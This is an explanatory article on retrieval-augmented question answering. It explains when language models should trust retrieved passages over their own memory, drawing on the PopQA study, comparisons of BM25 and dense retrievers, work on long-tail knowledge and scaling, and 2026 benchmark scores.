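# When Language Models Should Trust Retrieved Evidence over Their Own Memory

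## Answers from a model's weights and answers from retrieved text

A language model can answer a factual question from memory or with the help of a passage retrieved by a search system, and the two answers sometimes differ. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen et al., 2022) tested a range of models on about 14,000 questions, including "Who was the director of Black?" Given only the question, OpenAI's GPT-3 correctly named Sanjay Leela Bhansali. The researchers also searched Wikipedia using the question and added the best match to the prompt, which was a biography of Noel Black, an American film and television director. Given this text, GPT-3 answered "Noel Black" instead.

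Retrieved text can also correct an error in the model's memory. Asked who directed *The White Suit*, GPT-3 wrongly named Sachin Kundalkar when it answered from memory. Given a passage about the Serbian filmmaker Lazar Ristovski, it correctly named him.

A model's *parametric memory* is the factual knowledge held in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. An *unaided answer* uses only that memory. A *retrieved passage* is text that a search system, the *retriever*, picks for the question from an outside collection and places in the prompt. Mallen and colleagues call this outside text "non-parametric memory".

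### Facts in the weights

Researchers usually write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (*Black*, director, Sanjay Leela Bhansali). Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia, stores facts in this form, and Mallen and colleagues turned its triples into questions by inserting each subject into a fixed template. This is why the question says only "*Black*", where a person would probably have said "the film *Black*".

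A language model learns facts by predicting missing or upcoming words in text, not from triples (subject, relation, object) that someone enters. After processing many sentences about Dante, it gives "Florence" a high probability after "Dante was born in". *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019) tested this by rewriting triples as sentences with a blank and checking whether the model ranked the right word first among about 21,000 candidates. On the paper's largest set of facts, averaged over 41 relations, Google's BERT-large ranked the right word first 32.3% of the time. Its score was 74.5% on one-to-one relations such as "capital of", but only 24.3% on relations where a subject can have several objects and an object several subjects.

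Some of the 32% could be good guessing, since a rule that always gives the most common answer for a relation scores 22% on the same set. Petroni and colleagues warned that BERT might only have learned which words appear together. The wrong answers look like guesses too. Francesco Bartolomeo Conti was born in Florence, but BERT-large ranked Rome first, giving each city a probability of about one in six. An Italian city was a sensible guess, but nothing in the output showed that it was a guess.

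Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters of a Language Model?*, moved from fill-in-the-blank tests to whole questions. They trained existing models further to answer without documents, a setting now known as *closed-book* question answering, by analogy with exams. Scores rose with model size, and in February 2020 they reported beating systems that look things up on benchmarks including Natural Questions, a collection of real Google queries. By May, Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, had a retrieval system that scored 44.5% on Natural Questions, against 36.6% for the best closed-book model, which had 11 billion parameters. The part of the retrieval system that wrote the answers had 400 million.

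A model's memory is likely to be less reliable on the *long tail*, the enormous number of facts about seldom-mentioned subjects. Suppose 100 famous subjects get 100,000 questions a month each, and a million obscure subjects get ten each. Each group then accounts for ten million questions. If every subject has ten facts worth asking about, a model can cover the famous subjects with 1,000 facts. To cover the obscure ones, it would need to know ten million, most of which the training text mentions only a handful of times, if at all. Mallen and colleagues measured a subject's *popularity* by its monthly Wikipedia page views and found that models answering without retrieved text did much worse on unpopular subjects.

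### How a passage reaches the prompt

A retrieval-augmented system indexes its source text before it receives any questions. In *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020) split the English Wikipedia of December 2018 into 21,015,324 passages of 100 words and indexed them. When a question arrives, the retriever scores the passages against it and returns the best few. The system copies these into the prompt with the question, and the model writes an answer. The model still uses its weights to produce the answer, so what it learned in training can conflict with the retrieved passages.

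Retrievers score passages in two main ways. BM25, which Stephen Robertson and colleagues developed in the 1990s, matches words. van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, give the formula. For a question *q* and a passage *d*, sum over each word *t* of the question:

BM25(q, d) = Σ IDF(t) · f · (k₁ + 1) / (f + k₁ · (1 − b + b · |d| / avgdl))

*f* is the number of times the word occurs in the passage, |d| is the passage's length and avgdl is the average passage length. IDF(t), the inverse document frequency, is the logarithm of the total number of passages divided by the number that contain the word. In a collection of 21 million passages, a surname found in 1,000 of them gets a weight of about 10 and a word found in half of them about 0.7, so matching the surname raises the score much more. The constant k₁ makes each further occurrence of a word add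 less to the score. At k₁ = 1.2, in a passage of average length, ten occurrences count for just under twice as much as one. The constant b sets the strength of the penalty for long passages.

BM25 is blind to synonyms. Karpukhin and colleagues give the example of someone asking who the "bad guy" in *The Lord of the Rings* is, when the useful passage has the word "villain". Their alternative is *dense retrieval*. One neural network turns the question into a list of 768 numbers and a second does the same for each passage. The score is the dot product of the two lists (multiply them number by number and add up):

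sim(q, p) = E_Q(q) · E_P(p)

Training raises the score of each question's correct passage relative to wrong passages, including those that share many words with the question. The list of numbers representing each passage does not depend on the question, so a system can compute all 21 million lists in advance.

On Natural Questions, the dense retriever DPR placed a passage containing the answer among its top 20 for 78.4% of questions, against 59.1% for BM25. If the model will read only one passage, the *hit rate* is a stricter and more relevant measure. It is the share of questions whose top passage contains a correct answer (papers call it recall@1). *Rankify* (2025), a software toolkit for comparing retrievers, reports a hit rate of 48.7% for DPR on the same benchmark. A hit only means that the answer string appears somewhere in the passage. In one example from Mallen and colleagues, GPT-3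 was asked what country Pierre is in, meaning the city in South Dakota. The retriever returned a biography of a basketball player named Pierre, and GPT-3 took "United States" from it.

### Simple questions that defeat dense retrieval

Natural Questions leans toward well-known subjects. *Simple Entity-Centric Questions Challenge Dense Retrievers* (Sciavolino, Zhong and colleagues, 2021) introduced EntityQuestions, a dataset without that bias. It contains simple questions, such as "Where was Arve Furset born?", built from up to 1,000 facts for each of 24 Wikidata relations. The two methods ranked in the opposite order on EntityQuestions.

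| Share of questions with an answer in the top 20 passages | DPR | BM25 |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 80.1% | 64.4% |
| EntityQuestions, average | 49.7% | 72.0% |
| EntityQuestions, birthplaces | 25.4% | 75.3% |

DPR did well on the most common subjects, but its accuracy dropped quickly as subjects became rarer. BM25, which gives heavy weight to rare words such as uncommon names, was less sensitive to rarity. Rarity can't be the whole explanation, because extra training on birthplace questions raised DPR's accuracy from 25.4% to 73.9% on names that were not in the training. Retraining only the network that encodes passages achieved nearly all of this gain (72.8%), while retraining only the question network raised accuracy to 45.4%. The main problem seems to be that DPR's representations of passages that answer birthplace questions are too close together to distinguish reliably.

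Later work narrowed the gap. *Salient Phrase Aware Dense Retrieval* (2021) describes a dense retriever trained to imitate a word-matching one. Combined with DPR, it reached 74.0% on EntityQuestions, against 70.8% for BM25 in the same comparison. Adding the BM25 and DPR scores gave 73.3%, so most of the benefit was available without new training. Van Duijn and colleagues still recommend such a hybrid as the starting point for a new system, followed by a slower model that re-ranks the top hundred candidates.

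A dense retriever is most likely to return the wrong passage on obscure subjects, which are also where a model most needs retrieval. Retrieval can still give better answers on these subjects, because the model's answers from memory are so poor, but a system can't assume that the retriever is reliable where the model's memory is weak.

### Following a source and being right to follow it

Lewis and colleagues, who gave retrieval-augmented generation its name, let the retriever's confidence temper the answer. Their model computed an answer's probability under each of several passages and averaged, weighting each passage by its retrieval score:

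p(answer | question) ≈ Σ p(passage | question) · p(answer | question, passage)

If one passage has weight 0.6 and makes an answer 50% likely, and another has weight 0.4 and makes it 90% likely, the answer's overall probability is 0.30 + 0.36 = 0.66. Mallen and colleagues used a simpler method, pasting only the top passage into the prompt. GPT-3 therefore received the biography of Noel Black with no sign of how well it matched the question.

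Two results from Lewis and colleagues show both sources at work in one system. They asked it who held each of 82 political offices that had changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018, switching the Wikipedia index but leaving the model unchanged. The system named 70% of the 2016 leaders with the 2016 index and 68% of the 2018 leaders with the 2018 index. With the wrong year's index, it named only 12% of the 2016 leaders and 4% of the 2018 leaders, so its answers tracked the retrieved text. On Natural Questions, however, the system was still right 11.8% of the time when no retrieved passage contained the answer. Clues in the passages may have helped with some of those correct answers, but the rest must have come from the weights. A system that can only copy answers from passages scores zero in such cases because, as *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* (2020) points out, it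 cannot recover from a failed search.

The index swap is evidence about which source a model follows, which people often confuse with which source it should follow. To test which one it follows, researchers can give the model passages that contradict the answer it gives without them, then check which answer it gives, regardless of which is true. Deciding which source it should follow requires knowing which is more likely to be right.

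How often a model follows the passage and how accurate it is don't determine each other. Suppose a model's memory and the passage disagree on 100 questions, with the passage right on 70 and memory right on the other 30. A model that follows the passage on 70 questions could answer all 100 correctly if those are the 70 where the passage is right. It would answer only 40 correctly if the 70 included all 30 questions where the passage is wrong.

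Mallen and colleagues compared accuracy with and without a passage. This gives evidence about when a passage helps, but doesn't measure how often models follow it. They note earlier findings that even models built to use retrieval can ignore the retrieved text. How much a model relies on a passage also depends on its training. *Deciphering the Interplay of Parametric and Non-parametric Memory in Retrieval-augmented Language Models* (2024) points out that Atlas, a retrieval-augmented model, received passages of uneven quality during training and had to learn to rely on its weights when the passages were poor.

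Whether a model "should" trust a passage can be judged in hindsight or by what was known beforehand. In hindsight, GPT-3 should have kept its answer of Bhansali. But a system has to choose before it knows the correct answer, and a policy of trusting passages that are right 70% of the time can be a good policy and still give the wrong answer about *Black*. The practical question is whether something observable beforehand, such as the subject's popularity or the model's own uncertainty, separates the cases where trusting the passage helps from those where it hurts.

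### Why not retrieve every time?

Retrieving text for every question, the obvious default, costs more than relying on the model's memory. In 2022, Mallen and colleagues paid $0.46 per 1,000 questions for GPT-3's unaided answers and $3.08 with a passage from a dense retriever. Those prices are dated, but the ratio of between six and seven to one comes from the longer prompt. It is probably near the high end, because the questions alone were only a few words long. One more paragraph would matter much less in a system whose prompts are already pages long.

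Delay follows the same pattern. For GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, adding the passage almost doubled the time per answer. The search itself can be fast. Karpukhin and colleagues' system handled 995 questions a second, but it first needed 8.8 hours on eight graphics processors to encode Wikipedia and another 8.5 hours to build the index, while BM25 needed about 30 minutes in total. *From Lookups to Lessons*, a paper from November 2026, cites storage and running costs as reasons to distill retrieved knowledge into a trained memory that needs no search at answering time.

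The more serious objection is that passages can make answers worse. Van Duijn and colleagues warn that "always-on" retrieval can hurt accuracy as well as efficiency. In the 2022 figures, a passage corrected a wrong answer on 17% of questions and made a right answer wrong on 10%. Retrieving every time still beat never retrieving on that dataset, but it led GPT-3 to give wrong answers to 10 of every 34 questions that it had answered correctly by itself. A *retrieval gate* is a rule or trained component that tries to predict whether a passage will help or hurt, and decides for each question whether to search.

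## The 2022 study by Mallen and colleagues

To find out when a passage helps, Mallen and colleagues needed questions about subjects at every level of popularity and a measure of each subject's popularity. No existing dataset offered both. Natural Questions leans toward well-known subjects, and a single question can mention several of them, which makes it unclear whose popularity to measure. The fill-in-the-blank facts that Petroni and colleagues used have one-word answers, while real answers are often full names or titles. EntityQuestions includes plenty of obscure subjects but doesn't link them to their Wikidata entries, so researchers can't reliably look up their page views. The team therefore built its own dataset, PopQA, and repeated a smaller set of experiments on EntityQuestions as a check.

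### Building PopQA

PopQA covers 16 relation types, including occupation, birthplace, genre, country, director, author, mother, religion, sport and color. Each has its own question template, such as "Who is the author of [subject]?" If Wikidata lists several objects for a subject and relation, any of them counts as correct. Mallen and colleagues tried other wordings early on, but these made little difference to the results.

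A plain random draw from Wikidata would consist almost entirely of obscure subjects and leave too few famous ones for comparison. Mallen and colleagues therefore favored subjects that come up often on the web. They kept a fact only if

f > exp(8R − 6)

where R is a random number between 0 and 1, and f is the frequency of the subject's names in an 800-megabyte sample of web text. Rearranged, the chance of keeping a fact is (ln f + 6) / 8. Each tenfold rise in f adds about 29 percentage points to that chance, which reaches 100% at f ≈ 7.4. Once a relation had 2,000 facts, they stopped adding to it.

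The rule excludes any subject whose names never appear in the sample (f = 0), so PopQA leaves out the rarest subjects in the long tail. Because the count uses exact matches, the rule also easily admits subjects whose names are ordinary words. For the film *Black*, every "Black" in the sample counts as a mention. This may be one reason PopQA has so many ambiguous titles.

The weighting also means that an overall PopQA score measures neither the share of all facts that a model knows nor the share of real users' questions that it would answer correctly. The same model would score higher on a mix with more famous subjects. It is safer to compare two models or methods on the same questions.

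The researchers switched to a different measure of popularity, monthly Wikipedia page views, to analyze the results. Counting how often each subject appears in a model's training text would be more direct, but it requires working out who or what each name refers to across billions of words, and OpenAI had not released GPT-3's training text.

### Ten models, four conditions

The study tested four sizes of Meta's OPT, from 1.3 to 13 billion parameters; four models from the research group EleutherAI (GPT-Neo 1.3B and 2.7B, GPT-J 6B and GPT-NeoX 20B); and two versions of OpenAI's GPT-3, davinci-002 and davinci-003. All ten are old models now. Some of today's models with 8 billion parameters come close to GPT-3's score on PopQA, and the largest far exceed it. The researchers gave the models no extra training. They left out T5, the model family Roberts and colleagues used for their closed-book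 results, because its training already includes question answering.

The prompt was just "Q:", the question and "A:". The OPT and EleutherAI models also received 15 solved examples, one from each of the other relation types. GPT-3 received none, because the examples would have raised the cost of its experiments from $275 to more than $3,000. This makes the comparison slightly uneven, probably to GPT-3's disadvantage.

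Mallen and colleagues counted a response as correct if it contained an accepted answer. This rule is easy to apply but favors long responses. When asked who produced *The Faculty*, GPT-3 without retrieval named both Elizabeth Avellan and Robert Rodriguez, and was marked correct because the accepted answer was Rodriguez. With a retrieved passage in the prompt, it named only Avellan, so they counted the case as one where retrieval did harm.

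Each model answered every question under four conditions:

- **Unaided:** the question alone.
- **BM25:** the question plus the top paragraph that word matching found in a 2018 copy of Wikipedia.
- **Contriever:** the same, with a dense retriever. Its developers trained it on unlabeled text, and the version in the study had further training on search queries paired with relevant passages.
- **GenRead:** the model first writes its own background passage, then answers with that passage in the prompt.

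GenRead helps separate the effect of new facts from the effect of having any relevant text in the prompt, because it adds no outside information. It was also slow, taking 70 seconds per question with GPT-NeoX.

### Accuracy and popularity

Without retrieval, GPT-3 (davinci-003) answered about 35% of PopQA correctly and GPT-NeoX about 25%. Both did better on popular subjects. The correlation between correctness and the logarithm of a subject's page views was roughly 0.4 for GPT-3 and 0.1 for the smallest GPT-Neo. Anyone can look up page views in advance, so they are a useful predictor of whether GPT-3 will be right. But popularity accounted for only about 16% of the variation in its correctness (0.4 squared), and GPT-3 still got many questions about famous subjects wrong and some about obscure ones right.

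The correlation was weak in small models because they had memorized little about any subject, famous or obscure. Mallen and colleagues found that the models' correct answers often came from using clues in the name or giving the most common answer for a relation. Both methods work about as well for obscure subjects as for famous ones.

On the 4,000 least popular questions, larger models had only a small advantage. GPT-J scored 15% (16% in the paper's introduction), GPT-NeoX 16% and GPT-3 (davinci-003) 19%. Each figure has a margin of error of about one point, so GPT-3's lead is real. Given the overall scores, its lead over GPT-NeoX on the other 10,000 or so questions must have been about 13 points. Most of the improvement with size came from subjects with more than 10,000 page views a month.

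Retrieving a passage improved accuracy on rare subjects far more than using a bigger model did. With Contriever, GPT-Neo 2.7B beat unaided davinci-003 on the 4,000 least popular questions. Over the whole dataset, even the 1.3B model with Contriever was about level with GPT-3 or slightly ahead. Contriever generally did better than BM25, but BM25 did better on the most obscure subjects, as the findings of Sciavolino and colleagues would suggest.

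GenRead improved small models' accuracy little or not at all. It improved GPT-3's considerably, especially davinci-003's, but accuracy on unpopular subjects stayed low because a model can't write a useful background passage about a film that barely appeared in its training data. For well-known subjects, GPT-3 often answered better from its own knowledge, and adding a retrieved paragraph helped little or made the answers worse.

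### Questions that a model can guess

The study explains what models know by both the popularity of the subject and the relation being asked about. For example, the question of which country Joe Biden was president of is easier than the question of which country he went to high school in, although the subject and the answer are the same.

Some relations are easy to guess. A person's name often hints at a nationality, and a place name at a country. Few colors are plausible answers to a question about color, and models often answered "red". Accuracy on country, color and sport was fairly high and depended little on popularity, and country was the only one of the 16 relations that showed no correlation between the two. Directors and authors are harder to guess because a title rarely hints at who made the work. On these relations accuracy was lower and popularity mattered more, with correlations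 of up to about 0.6 for GPT-3.

The scoring gives full credit for a lucky guess. Without a retrieved passage, GPT-3 placed Pierre, the city in South Dakota, in France. That was a sensible guess for a French name, and it would have been marked correct for many other places. Some of the 15% to 19% that models scored on the least popular subjects therefore probably came from lucky guesses.

EntityQuestions contains a more obvious shortcut. Many of its questions about the capitals of obscure places have the answer in the place's name. For example, the capital of the canton of Marseille-Belsunce is Marseille. Models did well on these questions and on those about famous places, and worst on those about places in between. A straight-line correlation describes this U-shaped pattern poorly. For capitals, the correlation was negative on EntityQuestions but positive and fairly high on PopQA.

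Guessable relations can also distort results for the dataset as a whole. If questions about country happen to involve less popular subjects than questions about directors, obscure subjects will look easier than they are. To reduce this problem, Mallen and colleagues plotted some results against *relative popularity*:

relative popularity = (log page views − mean for the relation) / standard deviation for the relation

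A value of 1 means the subject is one standard deviation more popular than is typical for that kind of question. On this scale, accuracy rose with popularity much more steeply for unaided models than for models with a retrieved passage. Adaptive Retrieval, the study's rule for deciding when to search, sets a separate popularity threshold for each relation.

### Where GPT-3's seven-point gain came from

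GPT-3 davinci-003 improved by seven points with Contriever. To find out why, the researchers sorted the questions by whether GPT-3 was right without the passage and whether it was right with it, and calculated the hit rate for each group.

| | Right with passage | Wrong with passage |
|---|---|---|
| Right unaided | 24% (hit rate 0.83) | 10% (hit rate 0.14) |
| Wrong unaided | 17% (hit rate 0.88) | 49% (hit rate 0.11) |

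Adding up the rows and columns gives an accuracy of 34% unaided (the 35% reported elsewhere in the study differs only by rounding) and 41% with the passage. The passage corrected the answer on 17% of questions and spoiled it on 10%, so it changed the outcome on more than a quarter of them for a net gain of seven points. A system that picked the right answer whenever either method produced it would have scored 51%.

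The table also lets us compare searches that found an answer with searches that didn't. Multiplying each group's share by its hit rate gives the following counts per 100 questions.

| | Questions | Right unaided | Right with passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage contains an accepted answer | 42 | 21 | 35 |
| Passage doesn't contain one | 58 | 13 | 6 |

Retrieval raised GPT-3's accuracy from about 50% to more than 80% when the search succeeded, but lowered it from 22% to 10% when the search failed. Retrieval improved overall accuracy even though most searches failed, because GPT-3 already got most of the questions where the search failed wrong without it.

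The retriever found an accepted answer for about 63% of the questions that GPT-3 could already answer and for 31% of the others. Some of that gap may come from common answers such as "United States", which are easy to guess and appear in many passages, including irrelevant ones.

None of this measures how much GPT-3 relied on the passages. In the 24% of cases where it was right both times, it could have copied the answer from the passage or given the same answer it would have given without it. The 49% it got wrong both times don't help either, because the table doesn't show whether it gave the same wrong answer twice.

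### Limits of the design

Both datasets consist of artificial questions, and Mallen and colleagues caution that the results may not carry over to the facts people naturally ask about. One PopQA question is "What genre is Unknown?" The expected answer is fantasy, because the question refers to the pulp magazine *Unknown*. GPT-3 replied that unknown was not a specific genre of music, which counts as a memory failure even though few people would have understood the question.

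Mallen and colleagues also used only the top retrieved paragraph, for simplicity. They note that longer context often improves results, so the 41% score applies to this setup, and retrieval could score higher in others. With five paragraphs, the prompt would have included the right one more often, but also more irrelevant text.

Page views are an imperfect measure of how much a model has read about a subject, and they change over time. A remake can send readers to the Wikipedia page of a forgotten film without changing what an existing model was trained on. *LMEnt* (2025) used a more direct measure. The researchers trained their own models on text with the subjects marked, so they could count the chunks in which a PopQA subject and its answer appeared together. Larger models did better on facts with at least 100 such chunks, but size had little effect on facts with fewer. This agrees with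 the 2022 pattern and doesn't depend on readers' interests, although these models were trained only on Wikipedia.

Another limit is that page views measure the popularity of a question's subject rather than of the specific fact. Every question about a film gets the same popularity score, whether it asks for the director or the composer. An actor may be very famous while hardly any text mentions the actor's mother. Counting how often the subject and answer appear together captures that difference, but it requires access to the training text.

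### PopQA scores in 2026

Researchers still use PopQA. In *Beyond Math and Code*, Fan, Hao and colleagues (2026) ran six open models, including the four smallest in the table below, on all 14,267 questions without retrieval. *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company Baidu, gives PopQA results for three much larger models, tested before any chat training and with ten solved examples in the prompt.

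| Model | Unaided score on PopQA |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 17.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 18.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 21.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.0% |
| GPT-3 davinci-003 (2022 study) | about 35% |
| DeepSeek V3.2-Exp-Base | 48.7% |
| Kimi K2-Base | 51.7% |
| ERNIE 5.0-Base | 65.2% |

The best of these models answers nearly twice as many questions correctly as GPT-3 did, and more than GPT-3 would have if it had always picked the better of its answers from memory and with Contriever. Llama-3.1-8B scores more than ten points higher than Qwen3-8B, which has about the same number of parameters, so training data and methods must matter a good deal as well as size.

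The new scores suggest that pairing a current large model with the 2022 retriever would put more right answers at risk and leave fewer wrong ones to fix. In 2022, Contriever's top passage contained an accepted answer for 42% of the questions. If a model is right on 65% by itself, then for at least 23 of every 100 questions it would have a right answer while the passage lacked one. The figure for GPT-3 was 13. Better retrievers would reduce that number, and a newer model may be harder to mislead.

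Even the low scores of small models partly reflect how well they use what they know. Fan and colleagues trained their models on 6,621 questions from two datasets other than PopQA, rewarding both correct final answers and sentences whose subject and object often appear together in Wikipedia. Without retrieval, Qwen3-8B's score on PopQA rose from 21.5% to 27.6%, and Llama-3.2-3B's rose from 18.5% to 26.3%. Since the training questions came from other datasets, the models probably didn't learn many PopQA answers during training. More likely, they got better at producing facts already stored in their weights, or at guessing.

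Across all six models, the gains averaged 12.3 points on the most popular quarter of the questions and 7.0 points even on the least popular quarter. So an unaided score measures what a model produces under particular conditions, which can be less than what its weights contain.

Scores from different papers are hard to compare because researchers keep adjusting the dataset. *PretrainRL* (2026) removes subjects with more than one answer, which leaves about 13,000 questions. In *KARLA*, Crespin, Suchanek and Holzenberger (2026) used a subset of 1,399 questions about rare subjects and replaced ambiguous names with full Wikipedia titles. Qwen3-8B scored 27.3% unaided on this supposedly harder subset, higher than Fan and colleagues found for the same model family on the full dataset. The two teams prompted the models differently and only one replaced ambiguous names, so the higher score doesn't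 mean that rare facts are easier than common ones.

Crespin and colleagues also trained models to look up facts in YAGO, a structured database, while writing an answer. Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters scored 78% to 81% with the database, compared with 16% to 27% without it. The smallest model did almost as well as the largest, which makes sense if the database supplies the fact and the model only has to look it up. However, YAGO draws mainly on Wikidata, the source of PopQA's accepted answers. The result therefore shows how well the models can find the right entry when one very likely exists, whereas a search through ordinary text may have no answer to find.

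Newer models still tend to know more about popular subjects, but the pattern varies. *Beyond Questions* (2026) tested this outside PopQA, with 200 subjects at each of three popularity levels. It measured popularity by the number of statements Wikidata has about a subject. The researchers measured coverage (the share of the expected facts that a model produced) and precision (the share of the model's facts that were right) rather than a single accuracy score.

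| | Coverage: least to most popular | Precision: least to most popular |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 34%, 34%, 47% | 69%, 64%, 62% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 35%, 37%, 47% | 37%, 43%, 48% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 9%, 9%, 9% | 46%, 43%, 43% |

DeepSeek's results match the 2022 findings, with both measures rising with popularity. Llama 4 Scout produced few facts about anyone. GPT-5.4's results complicate the rule of trusting a model more on popular subjects. It produced more of the expected facts about those subjects, but a larger share of what it produced about them was wrong.

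## Why models fail on rare facts

A model learns only from its training text, so counting mentions there measures a fact's rarity more directly than page views do. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023) counted how many training documents mention both the subject of a question and its answer, and found that models did badly when the count was low. Most models of that time had probably never learned those facts. Tests from 2026 suggest that the largest current models have stored many of the rare facts they get wrong, but fail to produce them when asked.

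### Counting the documents behind a fact

The researchers used a program to link names in 2.1 terabytes of training data to database entries. They then identified the main entity in each question and answer from two datasets, Natural Questions and TriviaQA, and counted the training documents that mention both. For a question about the city where Dante was born, they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence.

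A document can mention both Dante and Florence without saying he was born there. The researchers read a sample of 300 documents and found that 33% had enough information to answer the question, while another 27% had some relevant information. So if ten documents mention both, perhaps three or four supply the answer.

BLOOM, an open multilingual model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of TriviaQA questions correctly when about ten of its training documents mentioned both the question's subject and its answer, and more than 55% when about 10,000 did. The GPT-Neo models showed the same pattern.

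The count has to be of documents that mention the subject and answer together. Counts of either one alone also predict accuracy across the whole dataset, but not among questions whose subject and answer appear together in fewer than five documents. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026), which uses 1,400 factual questions to measure how much a model knows, found that fame helps much more with some facts than with others. For things with pages in at least 16 language editions of Wikipedia, models got 73% of questions about names right but only 47% of questions about founding or opening years. For obscure things, the figures were 30% and 26%. Thousands of texts may mention a famous bridge, but few of them give the year it opened.

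### Removing the documents and retraining

The correlation between few relevant training documents and wrong answers doesn't show that one causes the other, since questions about rare facts might be harder. To check this, Kandpal and colleagues compared the models with the people who had labeled Natural Questions while looking at the relevant Wikipedia text. These people were most accurate on questions with few relevant documents, the reverse of the models' pattern.

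The researchers then trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on C4, a 305-gigabyte collection of web text. For each range of document counts (1 to 10, 10 to 100 and so on), they picked 100 TriviaQA questions and deleted every document that mentioned both entities from any one question. This removed about 30% of C4. They then trained a new model of the same size on the remaining text.

The new model did much worse on questions that had lost many relevant documents. On questions that had few to begin with, the two models scored about the same, because the original model had rarely answered those correctly either. Both models answered the same questions, so their difficulty can't explain the drop. This is good evidence that training on documents about a fact causes a model to get it right. The size of the effect is less certain, because the new model also had 30% fewer training steps and was slightly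 worse overall. Another model trained on C4 with a random 30% removed would have separated the effect of losing relevant documents from the effect of training less.

*Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) surveys the proposed reasons why ten documents may not be enough for a model to learn a fact. Training adjusts the weights a little after each batch of text, so a fact that appears 10,000 times gets many small adjustments in its favor, while one that appears ten times gets very few, and adjustments for other text in between can undo them. Training also rewards good guesses. If a model has seen almost nothing about someone from 18th-century France, predicting "peasant" will lower its average error more reliably than predicting the truth about that person.

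### Would a larger model solve the problem?

Training on more text of the same kind probably wouldn't fix models' failures on rare facts. Kandpal and colleagues ranked facts by document count in five training collections and found nearly the same order in each, with rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97, so a fact that is rare in one collection is usually rare in the others.

Researchers disagreed more about whether larger models help with rare facts. In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen and colleagues saw little promise in the four-point gain from GPT-J to GPT-3 on PopQA's 4,000 least popular questions. They suggested that earlier studies had found larger gains because those studies used datasets about popular subjects. But Kandpal and colleagues found a steady gain on rare facts too. On Natural Questions items with fewer than 100 relevant documents, BLOOM's accuracy rose almost linearly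 with the logarithm of its size (R² = 0.98, where 1 is a perfect fit).

Extending the straight line suggests that BLOOM would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters to match people or a strong trained system, over five million times as many as BLOOM-176B has. The paper's introduction mentions one quadrillion (10¹⁵) as an example. Such estimates are very sensitive to the slope. A model 40 points short of its target must grow 100 million times larger if each tenfold increase in size adds 5 points, but only 100,000 times larger if each adds 8.

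The two findings also differ less than they seem to. If GPT-3 has about 175 billion parameters, as is usually estimated, it is nearly 30 times the size of GPT-J, so a four-point gain is about 2.7 points per tenfold increase in size, a log-linear gain with a very shallow slope. The studies also looked at different parts of the tail. Kandpal and colleagues' rare questions came from people's Google searches, while PopQA's 4,000 least popular questions include some about subjects that hardly anyone looks up. Mallen and colleagues concluded that larger models can reliably memorize somewhat less popular facts, but that no model of practical size would memorize facts far into the tail.

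### How the gain depends on rarity

Li's study covers a much wider range of models and levels of rarity. Li sorted the questions into seven tiers using six models of increasing strength, from Qwen 2.5 with half a billion parameters to Gemini 3.1 Pro. For example, a question is in tier 3 if the third model answers it correctly and the second doesn't. Li then tested 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Overall accuracy rose by about 15.9 points with each tenfold increase in size (R² = 0.91), but the gain varied greatly by tier.

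| Tier | Points gained per tenfold increase in size |
|---|---|
| 1 (best known) | 7.2 |
| 2 | 14.4 |
| 3 | 27.5 |
| 4 | 29.7 |
| 5 | 22.4 |
| 6 | 7.7 |
| 7 (most obscure) | 2.2 |

Almost every model can recall the easiest facts and almost none can recall the hardest, so size matters most for facts of intermediate difficulty. This largely settles the dispute, because tests of moderately rare facts will show a strong effect of size, while tests of very rare facts will show almost none. The 2.7 points in the 2022 data look like the results in Li's bottom tier.

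Some of the close fit comes from how Li built the test. Larger models helped define the harder tiers, and Li dropped the roughly 15% of questions that a weaker model on the ladder answered correctly but a stronger one didn't. Scores on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions from OpenAI that has no such filter, also followed model size closely (R² = 0.90), though only ten models had published results.

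Li also tested whether newer models know more than older ones of the same size. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions on which reasoning helps, scores at a given model size rose about 2 points a month. On Li's factual questions, they rose 0.13 points a month across 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, with a 95% interval from −0.04 to 0.33. That leaves room for a gain of up to 4 points a year, but Li calculated that the gain would be about 15 points if the model size needed to hold a given amount of factual knowledge had shrunk as fast as the size needed for a given level of reasoning. Individual models of the same size can still differ a lot. For example, from its score alone, Li's method would estimate that Nvidia's Nemotron-70B has about 490 billion parameters.

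### A formula for size and frequency

Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, put model size and topic frequency into one formula. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, ranging from health to school dropout prevention in rural areas. An automated service checked whether each reference was real and its details correct, and a language model judged its relevance. The quality score runs from 0 to 1. The lead author co-founded the checking service, but it agreed with human raters 94.4% of the time. For 16 models that use all their parameters on every word, the best fit was:

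quality = σ(1.48 · log₁₀ P + 0.46 · log₁₀ S − 5.19)

P is the number of parameters. The paper doesn't state the unit, but the scores are sensible only if P is in billions. S is the number of works on the topic in OpenAlex, a public index of research. It serves as a proxy for how much training text covers the topic. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.

For a model with 70 billion parameters, the sum in the brackets is 2.73 + 2.80 − 5.19 = 0.34 on climate change, which has 1,222,665 works, and the quality is 0.58. On biometric voter registration, which has 171 works, the sum is 2.73 + 1.03 − 5.19 = −1.43 and the quality is 0.19. A model would need about 16 times as many parameters, or 1.1 trillion, to reach 0.58 on the obscure topic.

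| Predicted quality | Climate change | Biometric voter registration |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 0.26 | 0.06 |
| 70 billion | 0.58 | 0.19 |
| 405 billion | 0.81 | 0.42 |

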